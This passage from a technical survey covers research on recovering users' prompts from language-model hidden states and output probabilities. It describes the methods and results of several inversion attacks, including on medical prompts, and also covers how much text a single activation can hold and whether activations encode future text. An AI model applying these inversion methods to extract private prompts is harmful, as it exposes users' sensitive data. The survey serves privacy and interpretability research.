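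The errors were mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that common words are crowded together in the model's input space, so a slightly inaccurate trial vector can end up nearest to the wrong word. If they are right, names and numbers would be the easiest tokens for an attacker to recover. However, their list gives error counts, not error rates, and common words would be near the top even if all tokens were equally difficult to recover.

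The attacker can also tell when the method has failed. A correct token reproduces the leaked state almost perfectly, but a wrong one leaves a clear mismatch that carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

SIPIT remains the better attack. It recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 96% of the same prompts at 30.6 seconds per token.

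### Longer prompts and larger models

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest tests, in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They consider, for example, a service in which the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server then has the states at every position.

Their first attack, embedding recovery, searches for all the tokens at once. It starts with a blank input vector at every position, runs these through the model up to the chosen layer, and measures the distance between the resulting states and the leaked ones. It then repeatedly adjusts the input vectors to reduce this distance. Finally, it replaces each vector with the token whose input vector is most similar.

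This works well in shallow layers. In deeper ones, the gradients the attack uses to adjust the inputs pass back through many layers and can become enormous. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, they reached a magnitude of about 10¹², and the search became unstable.

For deep layers, Dong and colleagues use token basis selection, which builds each input vector as a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors calculated from the model's own table of input vectors. The attack adjusts only the weights and limits their size, which keeps the gradients manageable. For Llama-3-8B, it adjusts about 4,000 weights per position, compared with about 128,000 numbers for an earlier approach that gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

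The table shows results on Llama-2-7B for 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The model has 32 layers.

| Layer | Attack | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Token basis selection | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Token basis selection | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 56.0 | 4.0% |

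At layer 8, embedding recovery has the higher F1 but rarely recovers a whole prompt exactly, because it adds stray tokens. In one case it turned the date "2/2/2017" into "två017", which starts with the Swedish word for two. The earlier approach of scoring every token got an F1 of zero even at layer 2.

Both attacks need the model's weights. An attacker without them can identify a public model that the target was probably derived from, train a copy to produce similar states, and attack the copy. This didn't work very well. On mental-health prompts, the F1 was 43 for a medical version of Llama-3-8B and 31 for Llama-3.1-8B.

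The other option is a trained inverter, which needs only example prompts with their states. Dong and colleagues used T5, a type of language model often used for translation. An extra layer converts the states into inputs for T5, which then generates the prompt. On short prompts similar to its training data, the inverter recovered 61% exactly from Llama-3.1-8B, with an F1 of 97. On prompts from a different dataset, averaging 89 tokens, it recovered 13% exactly.

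For longer texts, Dong and colleagues selected the longest prompts from several medical and coding datasets. These results are all from a middle layer:

| Model | Attack | Prompts | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Token basis selection | Medical and mental-health | 97–98 | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Token basis selection | Coding problems | 92–95 | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Token basis selection | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | 86.9 | no |
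| Qwen2.5-7B | Token basis selection | Coding problems | 98.9 | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Token basis selection | Coding problems | 99.8 | 50–64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Token basis selection | Mental-health | 88.3 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained inverter | Mental-health | 90.8 | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained inverter | Coding problems | 60.4 | 0% |

The first two rows use the best settings that Dong and colleagues found. Every long prompt recovered from Llama-3-8B had at least one error, but most would be easy to read. In one, the attack wrote "boyfriend" where the original had "friend". The correct word was the third closest to the recovered vector, so testing the nearest few tokens against the leaked state, as SIPIT does, would probably have caught the mistake.

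The trained inverter makes different errors. It produces fluent text but may leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a prompt. It also did much worse on coding problems, which were unlike the general chat prompts in its training data.

### What depth and model size change

The exact-match rate of Dong and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2-7B falls from 53% at layer 2 to 4% at layer 32. The researchers suggest that deep layers keep fewer features of the input, but much of the decline seems to come from the attacks, because the search gets harder with depth. At layer 8, a different attack method raised the exact-match rate from 6% to 48% on the same hidden states. The F1 score is also higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which would be odd if the information disappeared steadily with depth.

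SIPIT's results support this view. On GPT-2 small, with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, its running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Each trial takes longer in a deep layer because the attacker has to run more of the model, but Nikolaou and colleagues think the search there probably needs fewer trials. But GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so some details could still become harder to distinguish after 32 or 80 layers.

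Larger models take more time and memory to attack but don't seem to be safer. Token basis selection took about 7 times as long and used 10 times as much memory on the 70-billion-parameter Llama as on Llama-3-8B. With the same settings on mental-health prompts, its F1 was 88.3 on the larger model and 78.5 on the smaller one. The larger model's states have 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096, which Dong and colleagues suggest may help the attack. The difference in F1 is uncertain because the larger model's score has a standard error of about 5 points. Better settings also raised the smaller model's score to about 97, and there is no comparable result for the larger one.

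The type of model may matter more than its size. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are about the same size, but the attack was considerably more accurate on Qwen2.5. Dong and colleagues suspect that a small difference in how Qwen2.5 computes attention is the cause, but they didn't test this.

Prompt length has less effect here than it does with sentence embeddings. The 4,112-token prompt, for instance, was recovered from 4,112 separate states, or almost 17 million numbers. Text that the model hasn't written yet has no states of its own to attack.

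## What one activation retains of the text before it

Decoders that predict future text, such as Future Lens, often read only a single activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) groups Future Lens with Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into a language model that then describes it in words. In the paper's inversion tests, Li and colleagues recovered input text accurately from all the activations of a layer, but less accurately from one.

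Single-state inversion is therefore the closer comparison to recovering future text. In both tasks, a decoder must recover many tokens from one vector, and the model has little need to store either past or future text there in full, because it can retrieve earlier wording through attention and compute later words when it reaches them.

### How Rep2Text turns a state into text

Rep2Text, the method that recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token passages, has three steps:

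1. The target model processes a passage, and the attacker keeps its last-token state *h* from one layer.
2. A small network, the adapter, turns *h* into 16 vectors of the kind that a second language model uses for its input tokens.
3. The second model, the decoder, receives these vectors along with an instruction to reveal the original text, and writes its answer one token at a time.

Each of the 16 vectors is a mixture of the state itself and something the adapter computed from it:

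*x*ᵢ = normalize(*Wh* + *g*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ)

Here *W* resizes the state if the two models use vectors of different lengths, *a*ᵢ is the adapter's output for position *i*, and *g*ᵢ is a learned number that controls how much this output contributes. All 16 vectors come from the same state, so they add no information, but they seem to make the state's information easier for the decoder to use. Recovery improved as Zhao and colleagues increased the number of vectors to 16, but got worse at 32.

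Rep2Text trained only the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages. Training the decoder as well raised ROUGE-1 by just 3 points out of 100. Unlike vec2text, Rep2Text never tests its guesses against the target vector, and a decoder for future text can't do so either.

### Results on 16-token passages

Zhao and colleagues tested four target models, each at the layer where recovery was best, and used Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder. They report ROUGE-1 as an F1 score. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated how well each reconstruction kept the passage's people, places and things (the entity score) and its subject (the topic score). All scores are out of 100.

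| Target model | Best layer | ROUGE-1 | Entity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 of 28 | 64 | 64 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 55 | 75 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 48 | 74 | 91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 28 | 46 | 72 | 89 |

ROUGE-1 scores vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of over 20 points for every model. Rep2Text recovered a passage about venomous snails perfectly, but it turned a list of shipwrecks in September 1842 into one for January 1840. It also changed a page listing people called Rob James into one with the same layout listing people called Mark Jones. That reconstruction had a ROUGE-1 of only 40 but full marks for topic and entities, so a high entity score doesn't mean that the names are right.

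Which model reveals the most depends on the measure. Gemma-7B has the highest score for wording and the lowest for entities and topic.

Some of these words could come from the decoder's knowledge of Wikipedia rather than from the state. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained one adapter on states paired with unrelated passages and another to write each passage with its words in reverse order. The target was Mistral-7B and the decoder was Llama-3.2-3B.

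| Training pairs | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own passage | 47 | 48 | 78 |
| State with its own passage, reversed | 41 | 42 | 74 |
| State with an unrelated passage | 8 | 9 | 40 |

Without a matching state, the decoder gets almost nothing right. The reversed test is also good evidence, because a decoder that relied mainly on normal English word order should do very badly on it.

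But a decoder can still use its own knowledge once it has identified the subject from the state. In one 64-token example, Rep2Text recovered most of the opening of the article on the film *Rush Hour 2*, including the director, the writer and one of the stars. A decoder that got only the title from the state could have supplied these names itself, so the share of words recovered does not measure how many words the vector stores.

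### Longer passages

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each passage length. They used Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder for passages of up to 64 tokens, and Llama-3.2-3B in both roles for the longest passages. They also tested Llama-3.2-3B at 16 tokens, which allows a comparison between the two models.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 42 | 93 |
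| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 28 | 91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 18 | 86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 13 | 82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46 | 26 | 88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 30 | 8 | 72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 30 | 7 | 68 |

The wording disappears much faster than the topic. ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, falls to 7 at 256 tokens, while the topic score is still 68.

As the text gets longer, the share of words recovered falls but the number rises. If ROUGE-1 is read as a share of tokens, about 5 tokens are recovered out of 8, 23 out of 64 and 77 out of 256. Most of the 77 may be uninformative, though, because two long English passages share many words such as "the" and "of" whatever they are about. Zhao and colleagues ran their test with unrelated passages only at 16 tokens, so it isn't clear how far above chance a ROUGE-1 of 30 is at 256 tokens.

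### Layers and decoder size

Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter at every fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, again with 16-token passages. The structure score is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how well a reconstruction keeps the original's grammar.

| Layer | ROUGE-1 | Structure | Entity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 62 | 69 | 88 |
| 10 | 48 | 66 | 74 | 91 |
| 15 | 48 | 62 | 75 | 91 |
| 20 | 44 | 56 | 72 | 91 |
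| 25 | 42 | 54 | 71 | 89 |
| 30 | 40 | 53 | 69 | 88 |

Sentence structure is easiest to recover around layer 10 and gets harder to recover in later layers, while the topic score barely changes. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B follow roughly the same pattern. In Gemma-7B, however, ROUGE-1 rises from 45 at layer 4 to 64 at layer 26, and the structure and topic scores are also highest at layer 26. A rule such as "wording early, meaning late" fits three of the four models.

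Larger decoders did not consistently do better. With states from layer 10 of Mistral-7B, the ROUGE-1 scores were 52 for both the 3 and 8 billion parameter Llama decoders, and 48, 47 and 51 for Qwen-2.5 decoders with 14, 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decoder's family matters more than its size. However, the decoders were frozen, so the adapter alone had to fit the states to them.

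Decoder size does seem to matter when researchers train the decoder too. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 decoder with 4 billion parameters recovered more than one with 0.6 billion from the same states. A separate model could answer 35% of questions about a passage's main point using only the larger decoder's reconstruction, compared with 30% using only the smaller one's.

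### A test on medical sentences

Zhao and colleagues also tried the Wikipedia-trained Rep2Text on medical text. A language model condensed 2,500 patient notes into single sentences of up to 25 tokens. For comparison, they trained vec2text on the same Wikipedia states. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with adapters trained on 32-token passages:

| Text | Method | ROUGE-1 | Entity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
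| Wikipedia | Rep2Text | 41 | 66 | 86 |
| Wikipedia | Vec2text, first guess | 38 | 53 | 80 |
| Medical | Rep2Text | 37 | 48 | 64 |
| Medical | Vec2text, first guess | 14 | 16 | 21 |

Rep2Text often identified the kind of medical problem but got the details wrong, and once invented an implausible body mass index. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an age within five years of the correct age counted as a close match. Vec2text did much worse. Given a sentence about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, its first guess described someone who was born and died in New York City.

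Fifty rounds of correction did not improve vec2text's results on either kind of text, although most of vec2text's exact matches on sentence embeddings come from correction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that last-token states give the corrector less useful feedback. A better guess at the text usually has a sentence embedding closer to the target, but next-token training does not directly require the same of last-token states.

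### Inversion from next-token probabilities

An attacker can sometimes recover the prompt without access to the last-token state. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this state, so the probabilities may reveal the prompt too. Morris, Zhao and colleagues were the first to try recovering a language model's prompt from these probabilities, in *Language Model Inversion* (2023).

Morris and colleagues trained T5 to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities that Llama-2-7B assigns to the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary when predicting the next token. The attack takes the logarithms of these probabilities, splits them into 42 pieces and turns each piece into an input vector for T5. The training data consisted of about 2.3 million instructions of the sort people give to chatbots. On new instructions of up to 64 tokens, T5 recovered 27% exactly, with a token F1 of 78.

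Most of the list was necessary. In a smaller version of the experiment, the 1,000 most likely tokens had 98% of the total probability on average, but using only these cut the BLEU score from 38.5 to 21.4. Much of the information about the prompt is therefore in the probabilities of tokens that the model will almost certainly not write next. A state can evidently contain a lot of information about past text that has very little effect on the next token.

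The attack recovers some details far better than others. In prompts with personal information added, it got 76% to 87% of countries right, but only 3% to 6% of first names and 1% of last names. Countries may be easier because there are fewer of them than names, and perhaps also because the country often determines the answer, as in a question about the capital of Uzbekistan. In an arithmetic problem about someone buying bread, the person's last name doesn't affect the answer, and the attack replaced Qahtani with Sally.

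Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed how close this attack is to single-state inversion. The model multiplies its final state *h* by a fixed vector *w*ᵢ for each token *i* to get that token's score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion divides everything by the same total, which cancels out when one compares two tokens:

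log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*

Each pair of tokens thus gives one linear equation for *h*. As many independent equations as *h* has entries are enough to determine *h*, so the attack needs only a few thousand of the probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know the *w* vectors still gets *h* up to an unknown linear transformation, and an inverter can learn to work with that.

This saving let Nazir and colleagues use the probabilities from several steps as the model writes its answer. These are the exact-match rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

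| Steps used | General instructions | Coding prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Only the general instructions resemble the training data. The later steps help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their answers. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". With 64 steps, the attacker effectively has 64 states, so only the first row can be compared with Rep2Text.

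Some attacks don't need probabilities. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write text backwards. Given a single answer, the model generates a prompt that would produce a similar answer, though it may not be the original prompt.

The first-step results of Morris and colleagues look much better than Rep2Text's, even though both methods use one state. Rep2Text got a ROUGE-1 of only 40 from layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B on 16-token passages, while Morris and colleagues got a token F1 of 78 on prompts that were often longer. The target models and metrics differ, and instructions are more repetitive than encyclopedia articles. The position of the last token may also matter. The Wikipedia passages stop at arbitrary points, often mid-sentence, where the next word may depend mostly on the last few words. An instruction ends where the model has to begin its answer, which depends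 on the whole prompt. If so, the amount of text one can recover from a state depends a good deal on the state's position in the text.

### Why these rates are lower bounds

When a decoder recovers a detail it could not have guessed, the state must contain that detail. When it fails to recover one, the decoder may just not be good enough, and the injectivity theorem suggests that this is often the reason.

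Several results improved without any change in the states:

- Rep2Text's token F1 rose from 48 to 51 when Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of training passages from 320,000 to 640,000. The gains were getting smaller but had not stopped.
- When Morris and colleagues increased the size of their inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters, BLEU rose from 38.5 to 47.8. Making the target model 13 times as large changed it by less than 1 point.
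- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* adds a second stage of training, in which the inverter writes eight versions of each text and learns to prefer the better ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions about the main point that could be answered from the reconstruction rose from 42% to 59%.

The last gain is probably smaller than it looks. The same language model scored both the versions during training and the final results, so the inverter may have learned to produce text that this model scores highly. The reconstructions also became longer, and the proportion that were highly repetitive rose from under 1% to 28%.

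The choice of inverter can also affect comparisons between layers. Rep2Text worked best at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the 2026 inverter worked best at layer 31 of a version of that model trained to follow instructions. The two experiments used different texts and measures, so they don't establish which layer retains more of the text.

Gaps between models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Gemma-7B's ROUGE-1 is 16 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B's, perhaps because its states contain more of the wording, or because they suit this kind of adapter better. Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter only once, which makes it harder to tell why.

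The results for Llama-2-7B show how much such a gap can depend on the attack. Morris and colleagues suggested that training a model for chat might remove information about the prompt from its probabilities. In Nazir and colleagues' tests, the older attack exactly recovered 17.0% of instructions from the chat version and 26.6% from the original model. Their own attack, using the same single step, recovered 24.3% and 27.0%, so most of the gap disappeared. On coding and conversation prompts, the chat version remained harder to invert.

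## How much text a vector could be made to hold

Rep2Text recovers about half of a 16-token passage from one activation vector, and a better decoder would probably recover more. No decoder could recover more than the vector's capacity, which is the most text that anyone could encode in it. The vector's content, which is what a model puts into it in ordinary use, may be much smaller than its capacity.

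### The counting bound

A computer stores each number in a vector with a fixed number of bits. If a vector has *d* numbers of *b* bits each, there are 2^(*d* · *b*) possible vectors. If a model's vocabulary has *V* tokens, there are *V*^*L* possible texts of *L* tokens. A decoder that always turns the same vector into the same text can produce at most one text per vector, so it can reproduce every text of length *L* only if

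*V*^*L* ≤ 2^(*d* · *b*)

Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives the longest possible length:

*L* ≤ *d* · *b* / log₂ *V*

In Llama-3.1-8B, a state has *d* = 4,096 numbers of *b* = 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from the vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256, or about 16.97 bits, so the limit is about 3,860 tokens. Some of the possible 3,900-token prompts must therefore share a state.

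This limit applies to a code that gives every possible string of tokens its own vector. A code designed only for ordinary English could fit longer texts, because it wouldn't need vectors for gibberish.

The limit may also be too high, because it assumes that all 16 bits of every number are usable. In *Cache the Encoder Within*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored activations from layer 12 of Qwen3-8B with 4 bits per number instead of 16. The overall score on each of five benchmarks changed by less than one point. In a separate test, accuracy stayed at 99%, but only 34 of 100 answers matched those from the 16-bit activations word for word. Most of the bits therefore seem to matter little for the model's tasks, though some affect its exact wording. With 4 bits per number, the limit for Llama-3.1-8B would be about 970 tokens.

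Similarly, when *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) doubled the precision of a model's weights, the amount of training data they could store rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

### Searching for the best vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can actually read out of one vector. They searched for a separate vector for each text:

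1. They put a vector of random numbers in front of the text, where the model would normally receive the vector of a first token.
2. The model processed the vector and the text, and assigned a probability to each token of the text given everything before it.
3. An optimizer adjusted the vector to raise these probabilities, for up to 5,000 steps. The model's weights stayed frozen.

This took 10 to 20 minutes on one data-centre chip for the longest texts. The table gives the longest texts for which the model got at least 99% of the tokens right. The random texts consist of words drawn from a list of 100,000.

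| Model | Book passages, tokens | Random words, tokens | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 bits | 501 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 bits | 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 bits | 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

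A single vector can hold 1,568 tokens, which is roughly 1,200 words, or several pages of a paperback. The maximum may be somewhat higher, since the next length tested was 2,048 tokens. Memorization of the books can't explain the result, because the models did equally well on fan fiction published after their training.

The length of a vector only partly explains how much text it can hold. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Llama can read out three times as much text. These figures therefore measure the capacity of a vector when read by a particular model.

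### Why predictable text takes less room

Llama-3.1-8B can read twice as many tokens from a vector when the text is from a book as when it is random words, because the model can already predict much of the book and the vector only has to supply the rest.

We can measure this in bits. If the model gives a token probability *p*, encoding that token takes −log₂ *p* bits. In the example of "So long and thanks for", the word "all" had a probability of 0.44, so it takes 1.2 bits. The word "the" after it had a probability of 0.77 and takes 0.4 bits. If the model gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability, the next token would take 17 bits.

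The cost of a text, *H*, is the sum over its tokens. The information gain in the table is the amount by which the vector reduces this cost:

information gain = *H*(without the vector) − *H*(with the vector)

Kuratov and colleagues found that each model has a roughly fixed capacity, in bits, for text stored in a vector. For the Llama models, this capacity is about the same for books and random words. The model can reproduce a text from the vector if encoding that text without the vector takes fewer bits than the capacity. Otherwise, the best vector reduces the number of bits needed by about the capacity, and the model gets some tokens wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, book passages take about 3 bits per token and random words about 6, so a vector can hold about half as many random tokens.

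The budget of about 4,900 bits is about 7% of the nominal 65,536. Kuratov and colleagues also calculate the share in tokens. With the vector, the model correctly predicts 1,094 more tokens than without it, which is 28% of the 3,860 that the counting bound allows. The percentages differ because the bound is calculated at 17 bits per token, whereas a token in a book needs only about 3.

At 3 bits per token, a 500-token page costs about 1,500 bits. That is less than a third of the measured budget.

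### When the model writes without help

Kuratov and colleagues measured the 99% accuracy while giving the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicted the next one. When a model writes on its own, it has to continue from its own output, so one early mistake can ruin the rest.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues found in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) that this happens often. On 1,568-token texts, their own vectors for Llama-3.1-8B gave 99.96% accuracy when the model received the correct earlier tokens, but only 40% on average when it continued from its own output. In related tests, nearly all the failures began at the first or second token.

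Their solution is to build up the text gradually. The search first finds a vector that reproduces one token, then adds the second token and continues from the same vector, and so on until it can no longer get every token right. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error. Limiting the search to fewer dimensions made it easier and raised the average to 1,697. The original estimate of capacity was therefore about right, even though many vectors found by the original method don't work in practice.

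The same change to the search raised the figure for SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, from 335 to 957 tokens. Like the recovery rates of inversion attacks, these results are lower bounds.

Tarasov and colleagues also tested how much the reading model matters. They kept only the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, briefly retrained what was left, and repeated the search:

| Layers kept | Tokens reproduced exactly |
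|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 4 | 400 |
| 32 (all) | 1,438 |

The vector had 4,096 numbers in every case, so the extra layers must help the model unpack it.

One of their experiments closely resembles the case of future text. SmolLM2-1.7B received up to 1,024 tokens of a book as normal input, and the vector had to encode only what came next. It could hold about 360 tokens of the continuation, compared with 335 tokens when there was no earlier text. So a vector has room for a few hundred tokens of upcoming text beyond what the model can work out from the context. But the researchers used the actual continuation to find the vector.

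### Two vectors and a single pass

In these experiments the model still writes one token at a time, and each token helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. They search for two vectors, *e* and *m*, and give the model an input of the form

*e*, *m*, *m*, *m*, …

with one position for each token of the text. The model processes all the positions in a single parallel pass and outputs one token at each. It never receives any of the text.

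With two vectors found separately for each text, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text or 512 tokens of random words, again at 99% accuracy. When all the texts used the same *m*, the limits fell to 362 and 256 tokens. Two different vectors seem to be necessary, since a smaller Llama model that received copies of just one could not reliably produce even two tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that one vector may hold the text while the other determines what the model does with it, but they did not show this.

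This makes long plans somewhat more plausible, because a transformer can evidently work out hundreds of tokens of a text before writing any of them. Mezentsev and Oseledets also tested whether a vector can hold more of a model's own writing than of other people's, using continuations of book passages that each model had generated. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum was 724 tokens for both the continuations and the books.

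### From room for a page to a page-long plan

These experiments show that a single vector has room for a page of text, which removes one objection to the idea that an activation may hold a plan for the next page. They provide very little evidence about whether a model ever stores such a plan.

The main problem is that the researchers already had the finished text when they searched for the vectors, and could make thousands of small corrections until a vector reproduced it. A model that reads a prompt computes each activation in one pass, without checking whether the text can be recovered from it, and the exact continuation usually can't be predicted at that point.

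In *GradMem*, Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the corrections help. They trained small models to store pairs of short codes in eight vectors and later return the second code of a pair when given the first. With 32 pairs, a model that wrote the vectors in one ordinary pass answered 44% of the questions correctly. A model that used one correction step answered 87%, and one that used five answered 99.9%. The models had only four layers, but unlike a model trained only to predict the next token, they had been trained directly to store information for later.

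In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) tested how much the training objective affects the amount of text that can be recovered from a vector. Some models were autoencoders, trained to compress a text into one vector and rebuild it. Others were trained to predict the next token. Badger froze each model and trained a new decoder to recover 512-token texts from the vector at the last position. The table gives the share of tokens recovered. Masked mixers are an alternative to transformers and don't use attention.

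| Training | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the text | 34% | 77% |
| Predict the next token | 5% | 5% |
| None (random weights) | 5% | 5% |

Within each column the vectors are the same size, so the large differences come from what the models learned to put in them. The 5% is a lower bound, and decoders recover a much larger share of short texts. But the same procedure worked far better on the autoencoders, so a weak decoder probably doesn't fully explain the low figure.

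The optimized vectors are also unlike anything the model normally computes. When Tarasov and colleagues put one before a multiple-choice question, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 62% to 41%, even though the vector encoded the same text as the question. On a test that required written answers, the models gave almost no valid answers, whereas a random vector did little harm. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors work through "brittle steering" rather than by storing meaning in a form the model can use. An ordinary activation has to leave the model able to write sensible text, so it probably has less room for a detailed plan.

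Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to make one of the two vectors in Mezentsev and Oseledets' method resemble an ordinary sentence embedding of the same text. Pushing weakly for this resemblance left the vector almost unrelated to the embedding, and pushing strongly made the reconstruction much worse.

The optimized vectors enter at the model's input, so every layer can help decode them. An activation from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B has only eight layers after it, so the model itself could probably recover less text from it. A separate decoder would not be limited to those eight layers.

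None of this rules out long plans. A plan could be an outline, which takes far fewer bits than the finished page. A transformer could also spread a plan over many activations, because the state in which it stores past text includes vectors from all the earlier positions. *L²M* (2025) derives a limit on how much information a model can carry from past text to future text, based on the size of this state.

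## What decoders have recovered of future text

Researchers have so far used language models' activations to decode the next few tokens, the broad topic of the next paragraph, and some words that earlier text already constrains, such as rhymes. They have not recovered anything close to a page-long plan, although an activation vector is large enough to hold one. In many of these cases, the decoder may have recovered the past text from the activation and predicted the future text from that.

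### Early tests on the next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 that continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The model's state at "in" must contain enough information to predict "New". The paper tested whether such states also contain information about later words, such as "York".

Their best method inserts the saved state into a different context. The model receives ten trained vectors instead of a prompt, and the saved state replaces the model's own activation at the tenth position in one layer. Training adjusts the vectors to make the model continue as it would have in the original context. This method predicted the token after next ("York" in the example) correctly 48.4% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the best linear decoder and 20.1% for a table of common token pairs. Accuracy was highest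 with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read from the last layer.

The 48.4% probably overstates what the state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text at such positions is more predictable than usual. Their method also receives the tokens GPT-J has written since, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". This may be why its accuracy hardly falls with distance (46.9% two tokens further on), while the linear decoder, which gets only the state, drops to 15.8%. They didn't test the ten vectors without the saved state, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-J could have predicted from those later tokens.

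A state can also help predict "York" even if the model computed nothing for that purpose. To predict "New", the model needs some representation of New York, and a decoder can read "York" from the same representation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such reusable information breadcrumbs. The alternative is pre-caching, where the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token.

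Ordinary training does reward pre-caching. Suppose each position *i* had its own copy *θ*ᵢ of the model's weights, and let *ℓ*ⱼ be the prediction error at position *j*. Training then follows the sum of the gradients

∂*ℓ*ⱼ / ∂*θ*ᵢ for all *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at position *i*. Those with *j* > *i* improve later predictions, which can use the state at position *i* through attention. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the *j* > *i* terms. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, so a myopic model's extra error compared with a normal model shows how much pre-caching helps.

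They began with an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a lot. At each position *n*, a small transformer receives a random number *x*ₙ and a random switch *z*ₙ, which is 0 or 1. The correct output is

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ

When the switch is off, the answer is just the current number. When it is on, the answer requires ten sines, too many for a two-layer model to compute at once. But the model can compute each number's sine as it arrives and store the result in case it is needed. The normally trained model learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines were never used. Its error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

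On ordinary text, however, myopic training did little harm to GPT-2, which suggests that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching was no longer negligible in Pythia-2.8B, a larger model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a later test on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, that also supports breadcrumbs over short distances. Linear decoders for tokens up to five ahead relied more on features that help with the next token than on pre-cached features.

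All of these models are small by current standards, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that pre-caching increases with model size. Their distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs is still useful because a decoder can succeed in either case. Breadcrumbs are as useful as pre-caching for predicting the output, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has a plan.

### Decoding the next paragraph

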